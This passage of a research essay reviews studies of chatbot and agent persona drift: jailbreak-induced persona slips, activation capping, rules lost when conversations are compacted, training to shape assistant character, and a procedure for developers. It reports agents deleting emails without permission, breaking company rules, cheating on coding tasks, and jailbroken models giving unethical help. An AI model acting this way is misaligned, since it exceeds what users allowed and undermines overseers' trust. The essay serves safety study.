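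With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The reduction is relative, so a jailbreak that used to work 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, the capped models suggested contacting other people and recognized signs of distress.

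Capping acts directly on the activations, so it doesn't depend on any text staying in the context window. It requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but their customers usually don't. Lu and colleagues tested it only on models without reasoning training, all well behind the best models of the time. They also used simulated users, who may not behave like real ones.

### Whether drift levels off

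The average drift across many conversations can show whether models return to their original persona after slipping. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of slipping into a bad persona each turn and never returns, 45% of conversations will be in the bad persona after 60 turns and 95% after 300. If it also has a 4% chance of returning each turn, the share will be 19% after 60 turns and will then level off at 20%. But after only eight turns, the two cases are almost indistinguishable, at 7.7% and 6.7%.

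Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off. They compared the token probabilities of three open models with those of GPT-4.1, their reference for good behavior. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier style and a personal anecdote. In another, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. The divergence from GPT-4.1 went up and down but didn't keep growing.

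To estimate where it would settle, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

If b is negative, large divergences tend to shrink, and the expected change is zero when the divergence equals −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so this divergence was 14.8.

I don't find this fit very convincing. We would also see a slope of about −1 if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, so the slope isn't evidence of a force pulling the model back. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, and with seven changes to fit, even a random walk would tend to produce a negative slope. The fitted slope for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders was −2.4. Taken literally, that means each deviation would be followed by a larger one in the opposite direction, so the divergence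 would not settle.

The effect of reminders is better supported. When Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fit the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B version from 14.8 to 15.7. Neither task involved a good character that could turn bad.

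A reminder may not need repeating in a short conversation. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested chatbots in 12-turn conversations with nine simulated users, where unsupported beliefs could build up. Regular prompts to stay grounded lowered the chatbot's endorsement of those beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. A safety-minded persona, given only once, worked about as well, and any difference between the two methods was probably smaller than 0.2 points.

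The 20-turn debates in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* give somewhat stronger evidence of levelling off. When the researchers repeated some of them with different random draws, each model ended up in much the same region. Models also ended up in distinct regions when they had no side to argue for. However, the researchers took the last turn as the endpoint, so a model that was still drifting slowly would have had one too. When different models debated, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Where a conversation settles therefore depends on the partner as well as the model, as Li and colleagues had found with their pairs of prompts.

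### Whether drift reverses

One conversation in the Assistant Axis study began with a jailbreak that told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. Qwen's position on the axis dropped, and it gave unethical answers. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and after enough of these Qwen's position returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had answered the earlier harmful questions in every repeated run, but when the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs, even though the jailbreak was still in the conversation.

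This is a direct counterexample to the idea that one bad act permanently removes the good persona. Lu and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the assistant is itself an attractor. But it is a single conversation, and the model only partly recovered, since it still helps with a fake passport half the time. The user also steered the model back, so we don't know whether it would have returned by itself.

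*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, November 2026) measures recovery on a larger scale, although it concerns facts, not personas. The researchers started with questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model up to four times, with growing insistence, until it accepted a particular false answer. The researchers saved the conversation at that point and asked the question again after editing the history in various ways. The table pools 126 such cases from five small models.

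| What the model could see | Correct answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 68 | 54.0% |
| The last challenge replaced by neutral text | 78 | 61.9% |
| The history without the user's pressure | 95 | 75.4% |
| The history without the last challenge and the false answer | 96 | 76.2% |
| A fresh context | 114 | 90.5% |

Even with the full history, more than half of the answers were correct again. Only 20 of the 126 clearly repeated the false answer, and in most of the other wrong responses the model refused to commit. Removing the history helped further, and a limited window should have the same effect on an old lapse once the lapse falls outside it.

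The pooled figures make the benefit look more general than it is, because one model, Llama 3.2 3B, accounted for 35 of the 46 extra correct answers. Dutta and colleagues found no advantage from starting again in tests of six larger models, which gave 79 correct answers out of 87 with the history and 75 without it. These models had mostly recovered with the false answer still in the conversation.

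Neutral conversation may also help. In a set of 47 milder disagreements, Llama 3.2 3B gave 24 correct answers when asked again immediately, and 33 when asked after five neutral exchanges. Its behavior recovered as the conversation got longer, even though the lapse was still in the history.

Dutta and colleagues also tested new conversations as an automatic remedy. Whenever a model changed its answer, their program asked the question again in two new conversations and kept the result only if the two answers agreed. On two small models, this cut persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction had been right, the models' correct answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, because the new conversations didn't contain the correction.

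## Keeping a chosen persona in place

A developer can protect a persona by lowering the slip rate, raising the return rate or shortening the run. The usual first step is a system prompt that the software never deletes from the context window. This mainly lowers the slip rate but also counters part of the 2023 argument.

### Instructions that stay in the window

In Nardo's three-token model, the software deletes the oldest token at every step. Robert_AIZI, a commenter under Nardo's *Remarks*, pointed out that it could just as easily keep the first token and delete the oldest of the rest. The commenter assumed that ChatGPT already did something similar, because otherwise users could have removed its hidden instructions by overfilling the chat box, and jailbreak writers would have found the trick.

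Robert_AIZI illustrated this by adding a token L, for luigi, to the model. The model never prints L, but it always prints F while L is in the window. If the software starts deleting at the first token, L soon drops out and the model eventually prints only Us, as before. If it starts at the second token, L stays, and a window containing L followed by Fs never changes, so luigi's state is now the absorbing one. The model also recovers if a user inserts a U, because it keeps printing Fs until the U drops out.

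The window in this example is as short as Nardo's, so a limited window alone doesn't make collapse inevitable. But the friendly state is perfectly stable only because L makes a U impossible. Real instructions make bad behavior less likely but not impossible, because softmax gives every token some probability.

Suppose that a permanent prefix, meaning text that stays at the start of the window, is R times as probable if the speaker is luigi as if the speaker is waluigi. In Hebbar's A/B model, when k As follow the prefix,

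P(waluigi) = 1/(1 + R × 2^k)

average wait for a B = 2 × (1 + R × 2^k) tokens.

With ten As and no prefix, the wait for a B is 2,050 tokens. Adding a prefix with R = 1,000 raises it to 2,048,002 tokens, about a thousand times as long, but a B is still certain to come eventually. In this model, each prefix token also displaces an A that would have doubled luigi's odds, so a one-token prefix is worthwhile only if R is above 2.

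A prefix also works against characters that a longer window barely affects. If a waluigi prints a B once in a million tokens, a prefix with an R of 1,000 raises the wait from about two million tokens to about a billion, even if the window has room for only ten other tokens.

Permanent instructions can also help a model recover. Suppose the polite and rude characters start with weights of 90% and 10%. Without instructions, one insult raises the rude character's weight to 96% and the chance of another insult in the next reply to 19%. If the developer's instructions favor the polite character by 1,000 to 1, the same insult leaves the rude character's weight at 2.2% and the chance of another insult at 0.5%. A second insult immediately afterwards would raise the rude character's weight to 82%, but both insults eventually drop out of the window while the instructions stay. Over a long run, the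 instructions lower the rude character's average weight from 10% to 0.011%.

In the A/B model, no instructions can outweigh the evidence of a B, because luigi never prints one. Bad spells still last 2,046 tokens on average, but the good spells between them are a thousand times longer.

All of this depends on R, which a developer can't choose directly. If a hidden villain is as likely as an honest assistant to appear after a prompt that asks for honesty, R is 1 and the prompt doesn't help. If Nardo was right that a rule suggests someone will break it, R could be below 1. An R of one half would shorten the wait in the ten-token example from 2,050 tokens to 1,026.

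Instructions can also lose influence while they are still in the window. Li and colleagues observed this and proposed forcing the model to pay more attention to the instructions. In such cases, the persona should change gradually, well before the window is full. If the software has deleted the instructions, the persona should change more suddenly, just after the window overflows.

### What software does when the window fills

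Permanent instructions help only if the software keeps them. Anthropic's API refuses input that is too long, and it stops a newer Claude model if its reply reaches the context limit. A refusal is inconvenient, but the developer can see it, and it can't silently remove a persona.

OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for the company's Ruby library, also lists refusal as the default. Developers can choose the "auto" setting, which drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. The description mentions no exception for instructions stored there, so a persona placed in the first message could be the first thing lost. Deletion may also begin sooner than expected. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that this setting cut anything over about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, far below the models' limits. This is only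 one report, but developers can easily check for the problem.

For long tasks, Anthropic and OpenAI both offer compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep recent messages word for word, and can write their own summary instructions if the default summary leaves out something important. OpenAI encrypts its summaries, so developers can't read them to check what was kept. Its interface restates a few settings after automatic compaction, such as the format of replies, but for the rest of the conversation OpenAI promises only that the summary carries forward "key prior state and reasoning".

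Other systems differ in what text they preserve through compaction. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work with compaction, keeps the original task prompt and follows it with the summary, the agent's last action and the result of that action. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can restore sections of its instruction file after compaction, but this feature is off by default.

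### Rules that disappear in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watched it rapidly delete emails from her inbox. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue.

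In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The rule against this survived in only 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary left out the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it.

Across a larger set of tests, the compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tried kept 17% of users' rules on average. The simplest method, which kept only the last five turns, saved almost none of the rules given at the start. Roughly the same thing happens when software deletes the oldest messages first.

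Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The rules were in the first user message, so after compaction they remained only if the summary repeated them. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each new summary is based on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, even though both were prompted to include constraints that should persist.

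In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries left out 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. They suspect that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, but not necessarily what it needs to continue correctly. Most persona instructions concern how to work, so they are probably at similar risk, although none of these experiments tested politeness or honesty.

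*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for keeping instructions out of the summary. Chen gave agents rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do what the rules forbade. Across seven models, the violation rate rose from 0% before compaction to 30% after it. Chen then gave three of the models the same company rules in different places and measured how much compaction raised the violation rate.

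| Where the rule was | Rise in violations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 |
| Tool output | 33 |
| Memory entry | 45 |
| User instruction | 50 |

The software always preserved the system message, so the zero shows that these models followed a rule that was still in their context. The check with a long, uncompacted history used only about 5,900 tokens, too few to test whether instructions lose influence over days of work.

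A developer can get much of the same protection for rules that users give during a conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting rules into a separate list, and append the list to every summary. This method kept 90% to 95% of the rules. Given a choice between an answer that followed a rule and one that broke it, the agent chose the first 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. Guessing would give 50%. In Chen's main test, putting the rule back after compaction reduced violations to 0% and added about 47 tokens.

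Without such a list, the loss is hard to notice because the work can continue normally. When Salle and colleagues forced more frequent compaction, the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, so a developer who watched only those scores would miss the lost rules. But lost rules can't explain why some of the agents started cheating, because they did so before their first compaction.

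### Training as memory outside the window

A model's weights (its parameters, not the weights of characters in a mixture) act as a memory that persists when text drops out of the context window. They determine how probable each character is before the conversation begins. In the A/B model, training that cuts waluigi's starting odds by a factor of 1,000 lengthens the wait as much as a permanent prefix with an R of 1,000, and it takes up no space in the window.

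Chen's results are consistent with this. Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 points, but it raised violations of common safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models learn to follow these safety rules in training, so the rules don't have to be restated in the context window.

Training a model on text about an assistant can shape the assistant's behavior, even without examples of that behavior. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no German replies.

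Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the same approach could make an assistant behave better. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AIs behaved badly or well in difficult situations. The well-behaved AIs often considered the bad option before rejecting it.

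The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it a choice between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. For example, the model could design its successor to follow the developers' goals or secretly design it to follow the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles, but none from the questions based on textbooks. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training.

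| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect extended to situations that the documents hadn't covered. The effect also persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents also worked when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of the base model's training. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.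 Scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points on average.

These results support Jan Kulveit's 2023 prediction that better examples of AI assistants would help, but the improvement is modest by the standards of the collapse argument. Going from 34% to 9% divides the odds of a bad choice by about five. If waluigi's starting odds fell by the same factor, the effect would be little more than that of two extra As in the window. The comparison is rough because the researchers designed the bad options to be tempting, which makes 9% far higher than the slip rate would be in ordinary conversations. The questions also had only one turn, so they didn't test whether the persona lasts.

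Developers can also train a particular character into a finished assistant. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a method with three stages. First, people write a constitution describing the character they want. Next, the method generates pairs of replies and trains the model to prefer the one that fits the character better. Finally, the model trains on synthetic text in which it reflects on itself. The researchers applied this to 11 personas in each of three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. A persona trained this way doesn't depend on a description in the system prompt, so deleting or poorly summarizing that description can't remove it.

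Later training can still change a chosen persona. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on good examples didn't prevent emergent misalignment after narrow training, such as training on insecure code. A fault in the weights is present in every copy of the model and in every new conversation. Developers will see a common fault in many first replies, but ordinary tests will probably miss one that appears once in a million replies or only after a trigger.

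No training method described here removes bad characters completely, so with a limited window and untrimmed sampling, a bad act is still certain in an endless run. Training can delay that act far beyond the length of any real run, but a developer has to show this by measurement.

### Bringing a persona back

Restating the instructions during a conversation can keep the model from slipping out of its persona or help it return after a slip. Dongre and colleagues tested such reminders and found that in some cases drift resumed in later turns. In those cases, a developer would see behavior improve after each reminder and then get worse again.

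Reminders have to be frequent enough that the window always contains at least one. Suppose a developer inserts a very strong reminder every 20 tokens in the ten-token A/B model. The window contains no reminder half the time, so however strong the reminders are, they can only roughly double the wait for a B, to about 4,100 tokens. A permanent system prompt avoids this problem because it is always in the window.

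Repetition may add little within a short conversation, as Liu and colleagues found in their pilot, but there is more reason to repeat rules when the software will summarize the conversation. Wang and colleagues found that rules were more likely to survive this summarizing, called compaction, if users repeated them, although the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

A reminder may also come too late. In the inbox experiment, restating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. One summary had already turned a request to suggest deletions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam, so the reminder conflicted with the task described in the summary.

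A summary could carry a bad persona forward in a similar way. In a sliding window, an insult disappears once it is old enough. If a summary mentions the insult, or a model in a bad persona writes the summary in its own style, evidence of that persona can last much longer. If each new summary has a 90% chance of repeating the evidence, it will survive nine compactions on average, which could be millions of tokens. A summary that leaves the insult out would help the model recover sooner.

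Chen showed that one model's summaries can cause bad behavior in another. GLM-5.1 violated company rules in 7% of cases after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The summaries had mostly lost the rules, so this result shows how much a model's conduct can depend on the summaries it reads, but not that it picks up a persona from them. None of these studies measured how long a bad persona survives in summaries.

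Shorter histories are easier to summarize accurately. In one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, about 90% of rules survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with the better of two prompts kept 36%. But compacting ten times as often creates ten times as many chances to lose a rule. A rule with a 90% chance of surviving each compaction has only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Storing the rules separately is safer than trying to time the summaries well.

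Developers with access to a model's internals can also use activation capping to pull it back.

### Starting again

A fresh session clears the window, so a slow return rate matters much less. The earlier model, which slips once in a million steps and returns once in a billion, would be bad 99.9% of the time in an endless run. A fresh session every million steps would reduce that share to 37%, and one every 1,000 steps would reduce it to 0.05%.

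If the model usually recovers by itself within 100 steps, the same limit of 1,000 steps only lowers the bad share from 0.01% to 0.009%. A developer needs to know the return rate before deciding whether frequent restarts are worthwhile.

The evidence from real systems is limited. Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations wasn't a controlled test. In experiments by Dutta and colleagues, fresh contexts mainly helped one small model, and automatic restarts lost users' valid corrections.

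A restart usually removes useful information along with the bad evidence. If the software carries notes, files or a summary into the new session to avoid this loss, it may carry the bad persona along too. New sessions would then begin badly, often with the same complaint or mistaken goal as the old one. Limiting session length also doesn't help when the persona slips at the start of a session.

A developer can shorten each run by dividing a job among agents with separate contexts. Salle and colleagues suggest comparing this approach with compaction in future work. Dividing the job doesn't reduce the total number of steps, so if the slip rate stays the same, there will be about as many slips as before, but each slip would spoil less work, provided the agents don't pass bad behavior on to each other.

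### A procedure for developers

The following procedure uses invented numbers, but a developer could follow the same steps for any chatbot or agent.

1. Define what counts as a bad reply, and run realistic conversations without an attacker. Say 1,000 conversations of 200 replies each contain no slip. That doesn't make the slip rate zero. With N clean replies, a 95% upper limit is about 3/N, so here it is 3 in 200,000, or 1 in about 67,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean replies. An automatic judge that wrongly flags one reply in a thousand would produce far more false alarms than real slips, so people should read the replies it flags.

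2. Check whether the slip rate changes with length. A developer should count slips separately for early replies, for replies in a nearly full window, and for replies after each deletion or compaction. Setting a low threshold for compaction makes the test quicker. Salle and colleagues used 160,000 tokens, and their GPT models then went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average. The results may look worse than normal use, since GPT-5.3-Codex also did worse on one set of tasks at low thresholds.

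3. Estimate the return rate from conversations that already contain a lapse. Slips may be too rare to provide enough cases, so the developer can insert bad replies and then continue with neutral requests. Suppose the model returns in 150 of 200 conversations, after 10 bad replies on average, and the other 50 conversations end after 30 bad replies each. The return rate is 150 divided by all 3,000 bad replies, or 5% per reply. Leaving out the 50 unfinished cases would give 10%, which is twice as high. Inserted lapses may also be easier or harder to recover from than the model's own.

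4. Set the length of the run from the upper limit on the slip rate. If the developer will accept a slip in at most one run in 1,000, the limit from the first step allows runs of only 66 replies. Three million clean replies would allow 1,000. If brief lapses are tolerable, the developer can count expected bad replies instead. With the estimated return rate of 5%, each slip costs about 20 of them. For an agent that can delete files or send money, even one may be too many, and the developer should also require approval for those actions.

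5. Choose remedies according to what the tests show. If slips increase after the window fills, the developer should first check that the instructions are still there and move any lasting rules out of the summary. If they increase long before that, more memory is unlikely to help, and reminders or further training are better candidates. If slips are rare but the model doesn't recover, fresh sessions should help most, as long as nothing carries the lapse into them.

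6. Repeat the tests with the remedy in place, using new conversations of the same length and kind. The developer should check both rates, because a remedy that prevents slips could still make them last longer. It is also worth checking whether the model still accepts valid corrections and does its ordinary work well. A new model version, a different summary prompt or a new group of users can change either rate, so the old estimates no longer apply after such a change.
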